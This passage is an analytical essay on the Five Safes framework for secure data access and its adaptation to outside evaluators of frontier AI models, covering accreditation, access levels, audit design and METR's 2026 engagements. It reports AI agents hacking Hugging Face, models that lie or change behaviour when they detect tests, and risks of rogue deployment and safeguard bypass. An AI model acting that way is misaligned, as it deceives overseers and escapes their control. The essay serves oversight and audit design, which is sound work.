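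Their objection about time has held up best. They argue that the framework assesses risk at a single moment, but people's motives change, one project leads to another, and new datasets appear that could be linked to the old ones. They compare the data holder to a cyclist who checks her helmet and lights before leaving but ignores the traffic, which is the main danger. They want risk to be reassessed repeatedly and users' activity to be audited regularly.

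The Australian Computer Society had already proposed adding "safe lifecycle" to cover changes over time. Green and Ritchie doubt that it needs to be a separate safe, though they accept that it might help connect the stages of a project. A holder can ask the five questions again every year, but the framework doesn't require it. A holder that judged a set of interview transcripts safe in 2020 was probably thinking of human readers, and language models have since made that judgement out of date.

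The complaint about the word "safe" is weaker. Culnane and colleagues argue that the only way to guarantee safe people is to admit nobody, and that calling an activity safe makes it sound more acceptable than calling it low risk. Green and Ritchie call the first argument a straw man because each "safe" is meant as a scale. But they admit that people have misread the term since the early 2010s and that a detailed explanation in 2016 didn't entirely stop this. An approver should therefore ignore the label and ask how strong each control is.

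Culnane and colleagues also dispute how far one control can make up for another. Some supporters compare the framework to a graphic equaliser, on which one slider can be turned up and another down. Culnane and colleagues think a house of cards is a better comparison, because a failure in vetting weakens the other controls. An untrustworthy researcher can lie about her project, memorise facts in a secure room, or record the screen of a remote desktop.

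Suppose that one applicant in 100 is dishonest and passes the vetting, and that the software fails to stop one export attempt in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, about one applicant in 10,000 gets data out. If the software stops only people who respect the rules, it adds no protection and the figure is one in 100.

Green and Ritchie's formula already treats the safes as dependent on one another, and they criticise a statistical analysis by Tam for assuming they are independent. But an approver can still use the critics' example by supposing that one control has failed completely and asking what else would prevent a breach. At UK Biobank, very little would have prevented one once somebody had borrowed a login.

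### Changes that supporters have proposed

Supporters have mostly tried to change how the framework treats projects. In *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, Ritchie and Tava describe a training exercise in which they ask people to rank the five safes. Participants have made a good case for putting each one first. Ritchie and Tava came to favour putting projects first after the Australian government's consultation on data sharing, where most concerns were about purpose, such as who decides what is in the public interest and how to stop people reusing data for something nobody approved. They see no reason to take a project any further if its likely benefits don't outweigh its costs and reasonable risks.

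This view gives the framework something close to a pass mark, because good security can't make up for a project's inadequate purpose. Green and Ritchie treat it as one view among several and say that none of the five Safes has inherent priority. The view also leaves open how to measure the benefit, which Ritchie and Tava call the most challenging question.

They also argue that the data holder shouldn't be the only judge. A holder loses nothing by refusing to consider sharing, but others may lose a great deal. A project that slightly damages the holder's reputation may also benefit society enough to justify the damage. An approver who accepts this argument can't refuse a project solely because it would embarrass the holder.

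The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, recommended in July 2023 that the UK Statistics Authority review the Five Safes framework. Ed Humpherson, its director general, then suggested replacing "safe projects" with "safe programmes". His example is a researcher who wants to study how wealth affects health but doesn't yet know which variables matter. Under project approval, she has to name them in advance and apply again if she guessed wrong, whereas programme approval would cover the whole subject.

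Humpherson consulted several experts. Some thought that replacing "project" with "programme" mattered little, since different groups use the two words for the same thing. Others suggested better descriptions of the data, or synthetic data that imitate the real records, so that researchers could choose their variables before applying. Ritchie supported a move away from micromanaged projects, which he thinks encourage researchers to request more data than they need.

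Broader approval would give each researcher access to more data, so a stolen login could do more harm. But narrow approval protects less than it appears to if it leads researchers to request everything just in case. A host could check whether this happens by comparing the variables researchers requested with the ones they used. Humpherson offered his idea as a starting point for debate, and the accreditation criteria that the UK Statistics Authority proposed in 2026 still work project by project.

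### What an accreditor inspects

The UK Statistics Authority has accredited environments against a minimum standard under the Digital Economy Act since 2019. Its *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments* lists the statutory criteria. An environment must meet government standards for holding sensitive information, use suitable technical infrastructure, publish its data policies, have the right skills and experience, and agree to appear on a public register.

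Assessors apply these criteria in two examinations. The security examination draws on the ISO 27000 series of international standards for managing information security. The capability examination covers whether the organisation can run the service competently. Under the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017 Processor Accreditation Guidance* (2024), the applicant submits documents for each control, and assessors can then tour the site, interview staff and examine records to see whether the controls work as described. The Research Accreditation Panel makes the final decision.

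The table gives examples of what assessors look for, taken from the guidance on capability and from the security controls reproduced in *National Safe Haven* (2026), an evaluation of a Scottish environment.

| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Projects | A catalogue of all projects and their conditions, sample audits, and records of research that went out of scope |
| Researchers | Procedures for training them, assigning them to projects and suspending their access |
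| Staff | Named people responsible for security, records of specialist training, and proof that leavers lost their access |
| Policies | Approved rules on de-identification, confidentiality breaches, major incidents, and keeping and destroying data |
| Equipment | An inventory, controls on USB drives and other removable media, and a log of destroyed hardware |
| Monitoring | Logs of what users did, on site or in screenshots |
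| Incidents | A log that includes near misses, and records of the lessons learned |
| Suppliers | Contracts that set security requirements and allow audits |

The UK Statistics Authority's *Data Capability Guidance* (2022) sets out 30 capability controls, which assessors grade as minimal, partial, capable, maturing or mature. To pass, an environment must be graded capable or better on every control that applies to it, so a high grade on one control can't make up for a failing grade on another. The weighted average must also be at least capable, but any environment that meets the first condition already meets this one.

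Requiring a minimum standard is stricter than the Five Safes, which let strong controls make up for loose ones, but the two can work together. The accreditor sets a minimum for how the environment operates. The people who approve projects can then weigh the purpose and the data, knowing that the environment meets that minimum.

But the minimum isn't especially high. A capable organisation must have all the relevant controls, but it doesn't have to test them between the Authority's reviews, and it may react to problems instead of looking for them. The register lists 13 environments, one more than the Authority's recent consultation counted. For capability, eight are graded capable, five maturing and none mature. All 13 are graded only capable for security, so that grade can't help a data owner choose between them. The Authority also warns against using the capability grade alone to compare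 environments that do different work.

The assessment report gives the grade for each control, and the Authority considers it appropriate to share the report with data owners who want further assurance. Owners who want to see the underlying evidence need a business case and the panel's permission. The Authority then shows them the evidence at a meeting but doesn't give them a copy.

Accreditation also partly answers the criticism that the framework treats risk as fixed, because it lasts up to five years and includes a security review every year. Assessors also review capability every year for a capable environment, every two years for a maturing one and every three for a mature one. A significant change to the organisation's systems can trigger a partial reassessment. If a review finds serious weaknesses, the panel can stop research under the Act, or suspend or withdraw the accreditation.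 New organisations can get provisional accreditation if their security controls and the most important data protections are already in place. The Authority expects the panel to ask them for a date within six months by which they can supply the rest of the evidence.

### Scotland's Safe Havens and SATRE

Scotland has accreditation arrangements for its TREs, which it calls Safe Havens. Three organisations run the National Safe Haven together, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits each one separately. National Records of Scotland and the Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre are accredited to prepare data, and the electronic Data Research and Innovation Service is accredited to give researchers access. Someone judging the whole arrangement therefore has to look at three sets of grades and at how the organisations hand data to one another.

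The register lists the Edinburgh centre's accreditation as running from March 2020 to 31 December 2026, after an extension approved by the panel. That is more than six years and nine months, when the normal maximum is five years. Assessors reviewed the centre in 2025, but its full re-examination is late. All three organisations are due for full re-examination in December 2026.

SATRE, a specification for trusted research environments, gives hosts a more detailed checklist of statements that they must, should or could satisfy. People who manage such environments developed it through the DARE UK programme. Under SATRE, for example, a host must audit itself against the relevant standards and share the outcome with the bodies that require it, should report regularly to its managers on how well its governance is working, and could use a formal quality management system.

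The *National Safe Haven* evaluation, dated 21 July 2026, scores each statement and matches it to controls in ISO 27001 and the Digital Economy Act scheme. This shows how much the three standards overlap, which would help a host that has to meet all of them. But many of the responses list the matching requirements with little about how the Safe Haven meets them, so an auditor would still have to ask for evidence.

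Jefferson and Smith report that the UK Statistics Authority is exploring how to align future versions of its accreditation with SATRE. If it aligns them, hosts could prepare one set of evidence for both, and the checklist would gain independent assessors.

### Standards for health and genomic data

Many health data environments have never needed this accreditation. UK Biobank isn't on the register, and the Authority's requirements excluded platforms led by the NHS. According to a spring 2026 job advertisement from the UK Statistics Authority, *Lead Processor Accreditation Assessor*, NHS secure data environments now have their own accreditation model, based on the one for TREs. The person hired will lead the Authority's work on both. Jefferson and Smith want independent accreditation across the sector, which the Sudlow review of health data also recommended in 2024.

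In the meantime, data owners set their own entry requirements. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* accept either ISO 27001 certification or a result of at least "Standards Met" in the NHS's Data Security and Protection Toolkit. The toolkit is an online self-assessment, so it has the same weakness as a holder's own answers to the five questions. An outside body issues the ISO certificate, but the certificate may cover only part of an organisation, so the UK Statistics Authority considers it and still carries out its own security assessment.

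The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, governs the use of health data for research and other secondary purposes as well as patient care. *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*, from the health policy think tank PHG Foundation, explains that the regulation requires the routine use of secure processing environments, with anonymised data wherever possible and a justification for anything more identifiable. These rules apply across the whole system, whereas a British data holder can often treat similar safeguards as good practice rather than a legal requirement. The foundation wants the planned Health Data Research Service to set consistent requirements in the UK, and wants them kept up to date as AI creates new threats. Culnane and colleagues would presumably welcome those updates.

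The UK government published guidance on safeguarding human genomic data on 2 July 2026, less than three months after UK Biobank learned of its breach. In it, the Department of Health and Social Care sets out how it expects data holders to decide who gets access, which existing cyber and personnel security requirements apply, and what to consider when applications come from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes the main safeguards as secure data environments, controls on international access, and security measures based on the Five Safes.

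Basing the measures on the Five Safes doesn't determine how strong they must be, so an auditor will have to rely heavily on the security requirements the guidance refers to. The government also addressed its expectations to holders it funds, which leaves out companies that collect genomes with private money.

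## Designing researcher access to a frontier model with the same five questions

Private companies hold the most capable AI models and usually don't release the weights. A company giving outside researchers access can ask the same five questions as a statistical office, but it has different things to protect, and the researchers will often be studying the company itself.

### What the company has to protect

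A statistical office mainly protects the people in its records. An AI company worries first about the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. It also has trade secrets, such as how it designed and trained the model. Some of the model's capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, are dangerous in themselves, and so is knowledge of how to get past its safeguards. Finally, the company holds its users' conversations, the only item here that resembles confidential microdata.

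In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. The arrangement was much like UK Biobank's downloads and had the same weakness.

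### What researchers need

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), an early attempt to find out what researchers need, distinguishes five types of access. Researchers may want to sample from a model (send it prompts and collect the answers), fine-tune it (train it further), inspect its internals, or modify those internals while it runs. They may also want background material, such as details of the training data, earlier versions, or related models of different sizes.

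Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. The papers included 25 on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and 19 on alignment, which tries to make models behave as people want. None of these 44 relied solely on an API, which lets outside programs send queries to a company's model, but five of the 15 papers on evaluating models did. This partly reflects what companies offered at the time, since nobody could do interpretability research through an interface that showed only answers. Academics mostly used models that anyone could download.

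A smaller model is often a poor substitute. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One described experiments in which a model is told that x and y stand for certain words and has to keep track of them. The downloadable models of 2023 did this so badly that studying how they did it hardly seemed worthwhile. Whether a downloadable model is good enough today depends on how far it trails the closed ones at the task being studied.

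Missing information can spoil research too. One paper attributed a model's behaviour to a training method, but its author learned after publication that the company hadn't used that method on the model.

Researchers now want more access than they did in 2023. Participants at a May 2026 event held by RUSI, a British defence think tank, no longer considered API access adequate for advanced models, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, so evaluators may need to read its raw reasoning or look at its internal activity. Participants also noted that sufficient access still had no shared definition.

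### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but the EU has not defined what that means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues tried to make "appropriate" concrete with three levels of access, which cover information and time as well as the model.

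| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers and raw reasoning, earlier versions, a version without trained refusals, safety filters on or off | Next-word probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the filters' responses | All internal activity, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, safeguards, assertions about the company's own tests | How the company ran its tests, settings for tools and sampling | Full test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data |
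| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the standards by their own interpretation, and they expect the match to change. They consider level 2 clearly feasible for companies. Level 3 was still experimental in January 2026, when they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Some evaluators have had less than the 20 days, including those who tested two of Anthropic's models in 2025 and had a week.

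The meaning of "appropriate" could matter more now that the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models. The Commission could itself request access to models from 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Which access is riskiest

Hurel and colleagues approached the subject from a security perspective. With support from Google, they consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and AI company staff, and built an Access–Risk Matrix that rates how much different kinds of access could contribute to different kinds of harm. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps an attacker, and a low rating means it contributes little. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the experts saw no risk to rate.

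| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from knowledge of its methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

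Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, while queries and test results are among the least risky. They call the ratings indicative, which seems right because companies have published little about actual incidents.

A company using the matrix should also ask how much risk an evaluator adds to what its customers already pose. The matrix rates queries as high risk for bypassing safeguards, but any paying customer can send queries. An evaluator adds to that risk mainly when the company gives her an unreleased model or one with its safeguards off. The company will have to judge the benefit separately, since the matrix has no column for what the research might find.

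### When deeper access pays

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. Goyal and colleagues tested a similar question in three simulated audits. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it got and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

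In one audit, Goyal and colleagues used a probe to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. They built 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and let the probe see between 4 and 100 answers at a time. More answers cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the answers, so an auditor can estimate it by collecting enough of them.

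Another audit tested whether a probe could detect a developer cheating by reporting the model's answer to a different query from the one it received. The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small classifiers, a probe given only the final predictions scored about 0.50, and making it larger or giving it more queries did not help. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the raw number behind each prediction, by another 0.06 with the layer of the network nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input.

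The remaining audit used a probe to try to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Without access to any internal layer, the probe scored about 0.73 after training on 100 labelled replies and 0.90 after 3,000. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 after 100 replies and 0.98 after 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. On average, more training data made up for most of the missing access, and for one model, Mistral, it could make up for all of the missing access.

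These results held only for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. On other kinds, the average score with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models chose a wrong answer under pressure, the probe failed almost entirely on two of them, scoring 0.49 and 0.47, and it did worse with more access. An auditor won't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so a company can't cite this experiment to show that one layer is enough for an audit of deception.

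The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so their numbers don't apply to frontier models, but the reasoning behind them probably does. An evaluator measuring bias could reasonably accept a generous query allowance instead of internal access, but one checking whether the company is being honest could not.

### Projects when the company is the subject

Much of the usual project review still works. A company can ask what the research is for, whether the plan is feasible and whether it needs the access it requests. But the company has a stake in the results. A statistical office that approves a study of low pay loses little whatever the results, whereas a company that approves a test of its own model may have to delay a release depending on the results.

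Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Position Paper* that companies may lack the incentive to decide access responsibly, especially when it conflicts with their duties to shareholders. Access that is too loose can let dangerous models spread irretrievably, while access that is too strict delays safety research and concentrates power over AI. Bucknall and Trager suggested that a board independent of the company's own research could assess each project. It would resemble the UK's Research Accreditation Panel, but that panel can't make a data owner share anything. The board would need the power to overrule the company, because otherwise the company could still reject any project that worried it.

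An evaluator also has good reason to withhold the full project description that a TRE requires of applicants. If a company knows which questions she'll ask its model, it can train the model on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. It also argues that auditors should be free to change their scope partway through, since a narrow scope lets a company technically keep a commitment while a serious risk goes unexamined. The US Census Bureau's rule against departing from the approved project would therefore be a poor fit. Humpherson's idea of approving a whole programme of research suits evaluation better, and the evaluator could file her detailed plan with a third party before she starts.

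Statistical offices seldom have a motive to give researchers false records, but an AI company might be tempted to present a better-behaved model than the one it sells, or to leave out unfavorable test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust.

At the lowest level, an audit lasts weeks or a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditors accept most of the company's statements. A second-level audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors check that the model they tested is the one in use, and repeat some of the company's own tests. The third level involves years of white-box access and the right to examine anything, and the fourth is meant to catch deliberate deception. Neither was feasible in January 2026, and either might cost several million dollars a year.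 Based on these very rough estimates, few academic groups could probably afford more than the lowest level without outside money.

The paper also recommends that if a company withholds something without adequate justification, the auditor should count that against the company in her conclusions, as financial auditors do. Researchers who use government records have no such recourse.

### People nobody has accredited

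No organisation accredits AI evaluators in the way the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers, so each company decides for itself whom to trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, could withdraw the qualification.

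The lack of a recognised qualification could weaken the EU's rules. According to the online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the company can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. Without an agreed standard for who is qualified, it is hard to test a company's claim that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

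The practical controls on people transfer easily. A company can train evaluators, name them in a contract, and give each an individual account that expires when the project ends. Hurel and colleagues single out stolen logins and access that outlasts its purpose as risks that make every other risk worse. Two of UK Biobank's leaks came through other people's accounts, which supports their concern.

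The law also provides some deterrence. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. But much misconduct is not criminal. A researcher who loses UK accreditation may lose access to every accredited TRE, whereas an AI company can only revoke access to its own systems.

Evaluators must be independent of the data holder, a condition that microdata researchers mostly don't have to meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Payment couldn't depend on the findings, and people moving between companies and auditors would normally wait out a cooling-off period. The paper acknowledges that many of the best-qualified people hold shares in AI companies and that excluding them all might leave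 too few, so it would let some of them do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties.

Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The same experience makes them better evaluators, so a company that insists on people who have never worked with a rival may get weaker research.

Bucknall and Trager would give deeper access to researchers who had earned more trust, but they admit that fair criteria are hard to set. Such a system favours organisations that companies already know. The UK's proposed provisional accreditation, under which an accredited supervisor oversees a newcomer's work, would be one way for others to gain access.

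### A model can't be de-identified

A host can remove the names from medical records and leave the statistics intact, but a model has no equivalent details that a company could remove to make it safe. The evaluator is often there to measure what makes the model dangerous.

A company could offer a smaller model, or the usual one with its safeguards on, but the results would apply only to that version. If the model doesn't help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can't tell whether it was unable to or refused. For this reason, even Charnock and colleagues' lowest level of access includes a version that hasn't learned to refuse. TRE users get a less revealing version of the data than the holder has, whereas evaluators often need a more dangerous version of the model than the public has. The Five Safes can accommodate this, but the other four controls must then reduce more of the risk.

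Data minimisation transfers better than de-identification. If researchers need only one internal layer to answer a question, the company can show them that layer and hide the rest. Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers can train a probe on a model's internal activity, or switch off one part of the model and watch what changes, without viewing the underlying values. Their interviewees disagreed about how much protection this would give. One thought researchers could map some of a model's workings this way, and another thought the map would reveal much of the design, such as the number and size of its components.

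OpenSAFELY's dummy data have a counterpart in a proposal from OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Auditors would write their code on mock pieces of an AI system and then have it run on the real one. This should work for planned measurements, but it won't help someone looking for unexpected behaviour, because the mock model won't reproduce it.

Models also change more often than datasets. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may alter a model so much in the 20 working days before release that the evaluators will have tested a different model. Bucknall and Trager want companies to keep old versions available so that others can repeat the work. A TRE can keep an old version of a dataset by storing a file, but a company has to keep the old model running.

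Users' conversations are different because they are records about people. A company can de-identify them, but this protects them no better than it protects any other free text.

### Settings that hide the tests as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes secure evaluation environments that resemble TREs in most respects. Auditors could run tests, examine the model's responses and simulate realistic use, while the environment prevented unauthorised disclosure. But the environment would have to prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. TREs have no such requirement, and their hosts normally log what users do. If an AI company hosts the environment and keeps a similar log, it learns the auditors' questions, so choosing a host is harder than it is for microdata.

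Some of the arrangements are familiar from other industries. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on company-monitored laptops. Firms negotiating a merger use "clean rooms", isolated places for studying confidential documents, and "clean teams", whose members see the documents but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. These methods protect the company's secrets, but the company can still see the auditors' tests.

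A technical solution would hide each side's material from the other. OpenMined tried its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using secure areas on advanced AI chips to protect both the model and the evaluation. So far this has worked only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models. Until then, a company and an evaluator who distrust each other will have to depend partly on contracts, as UK Biobank did before it had its platform.

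Unlike stored records, an AI agent can act on its surroundings, so the setting has to restrict the model as well as the researcher.

The research environment may also affect the results because a model, unlike a medical record, may change its behaviour when it detects a test. An environment with none of the features of ordinary use could be very secure but still mislead researchers about how the model behaves with customers. Simulating realistic use should help, but it also makes the environment harder to secure.

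### Checking what leaves

The weights are easy to protect at the airlock because they are so much larger than a research report. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, nearly seven million times the size of a 100-page report in plain text, which is about 300 kilobytes. If the airlock let out one report's worth of data a day, stealing the weights would take about 18,000 years. At one gigabyte a day, it would take five and a half years, or 500 days if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

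Confidential microdata are much harder to protect with a size limit. At one byte each, 100 facts about every one of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants would fill only 50 megabytes, and a single patient's diagnosis fits in a few characters. A size limit on an AI company's airlock needs no judgement about content, so software can enforce it. But the limit has to apply to all users' combined exports, and the airlock must be the only way to take data out.

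Someone can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 6 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the size of the weights. Exporting them would take six days under the limit of one gigabyte a day, but about 55 years at 300 kilobytes a day.

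Evaluators seldom need to take out nearly that much. The largest training sets in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection audit had 3,000 replies, which would be about 18 megabytes at the same length per reply. Hurel and colleagues also recommend reviewing evaluators' query patterns and forbidding them by contract to collect answers for distillation. Customers can attempt distillation through the ordinary service, so these precautions matter most for unreleased models and for raw reasoning that customers never see.

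Some small files need close checking. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed readings of a model's internal activity can help someone reconstruct parts of it. A checker could examine the specific numbers in these readings, as TREs do with tables, and pass summary scores quickly, as TREs do with regression coefficients.

A size limit does not protect ideas that fit in a sentence. A 100-byte sentence on how the company fixed a fault in training might save a competitor months, and a sentence that gets past the model's safeguards might be just as short. For ways past the safeguards, Hurel and colleagues suggest borrowing the practice of security researchers, who report a flaw privately and publish after an agreed process. A fixed deadline would keep the company from postponing publication indefinitely.

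Trade secrets are harder to check for. Statistical checkers can start from a rule, such as at least ten people in every cell, but somebody has to read the report to judge whether it gives away a trade secret. Often only the company's own staff would recognise one, so the company has to see the report before publication, even though it has an interest in how the report makes it look.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. If the company wrote the summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration, or to a body that sets audit standards once one exists. An arbitrator would have to read the disputed passages, so she would also need clearance to see the company's secrets.

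## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: the terms of access and publication in 2026

Nobody yet arbitrates disputes over redactions, so AI companies and outside evaluators have had to settle by contract what a report may include. The company usually keeps the right to redact the evaluator's report before publication. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, worked on such terms several times in 2026. Three of its engagements are the nearest existing counterparts to research in a TRE, because approved outsiders studied confidential material and the company holding it checked what they released.

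### Three engagements compared

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would keep running without human knowledge or permission. In August it published a *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms of that assessment.

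| | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and place | METR staff, using models and information that four companies shared | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, on OpenAI's premises | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people, at Anthropic |
| Duration | 16 February to 16 March | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October |
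| Material seen | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning; facts about how it used and monitored AI | More than 70,000 messages and files from agents; about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning | About 15 staff interviews; data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI |
| Scope | Whether internal agents could start and sustain a rogue deployment | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July | How far AI was speeding up research |
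| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take none | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |
| Redaction right | Each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Any non-public information |
| Published | One report on all four companies, which none of them could block | METR's report; OpenAI published its own separately | The assessment and a review of Anthropic's risk report |

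For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits after reading their comments. METR calls this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

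The pilot had a large gap, though, because a company that hadn't yet approved the release of its information could leave without METR telling anyone. If ten companies joined such a scheme and two of the three with serious problems left, readers would learn of a serious problem at one company in eight rather than three in ten. METR offered the exit to get companies to take part, and it concedes that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

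METR expected to spend only two days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI invited its team back after METR raised questions about how the company had assembled the datasets, and again after METR pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete. These invitations were generous and improved the report. But OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans for fixing the problems were out of scope.

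The team also had far more transcripts than it could read. If all three people had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript, and METR describes every transcript as extremely long. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. A TRE user with a large dataset can at least use statistical methods that others have tested.

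METR's time at Anthropic was longer and its access deeper. Besides the interviews and usage figures, it saw measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company would normally keep such material from outsiders, and Anthropic's redactions reflected that.

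### The redaction summary statement

METR opens each of these reports with a redaction summary statement on whether the company removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October 2026, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed.

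In the OpenAI investigation, METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction where it occurred. If they couldn't agree on how to describe an important one, METR could still use the statement to warn readers that something was missing. This makes it hard for a company to remove decisive evidence in secret, as long as the evaluator is willing to give the warning.

The statement relies on METR's opinion of what is important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting details that supported the main claims, and the report does not mark where.

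Redactions have ranged from trivial to severe. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. In the 2026 investigation, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers learn what it found in those passages but have to trust its wording. OpenAI also removed some quantities and part of one agent's name.

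Anthropic removed much more from the assessment of its research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop AI from speeding up research further. That analysis would be one of the most useful parts of the report for a reader trying to judge what will happen next year.

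A company's formal rights may be a poor guide to how much it will remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review, was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, but Anthropic made no redactions. Under newer terms Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), yet it cut most of the best evidence from the November assessment. Anthropic probably had less reason to redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues because they had read only its internal risk report, and so knew less that a competitor could use. If so, evaluators who gain deeper access should expect more redactions, even on better terms.

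### Conclusions without most of the evidence

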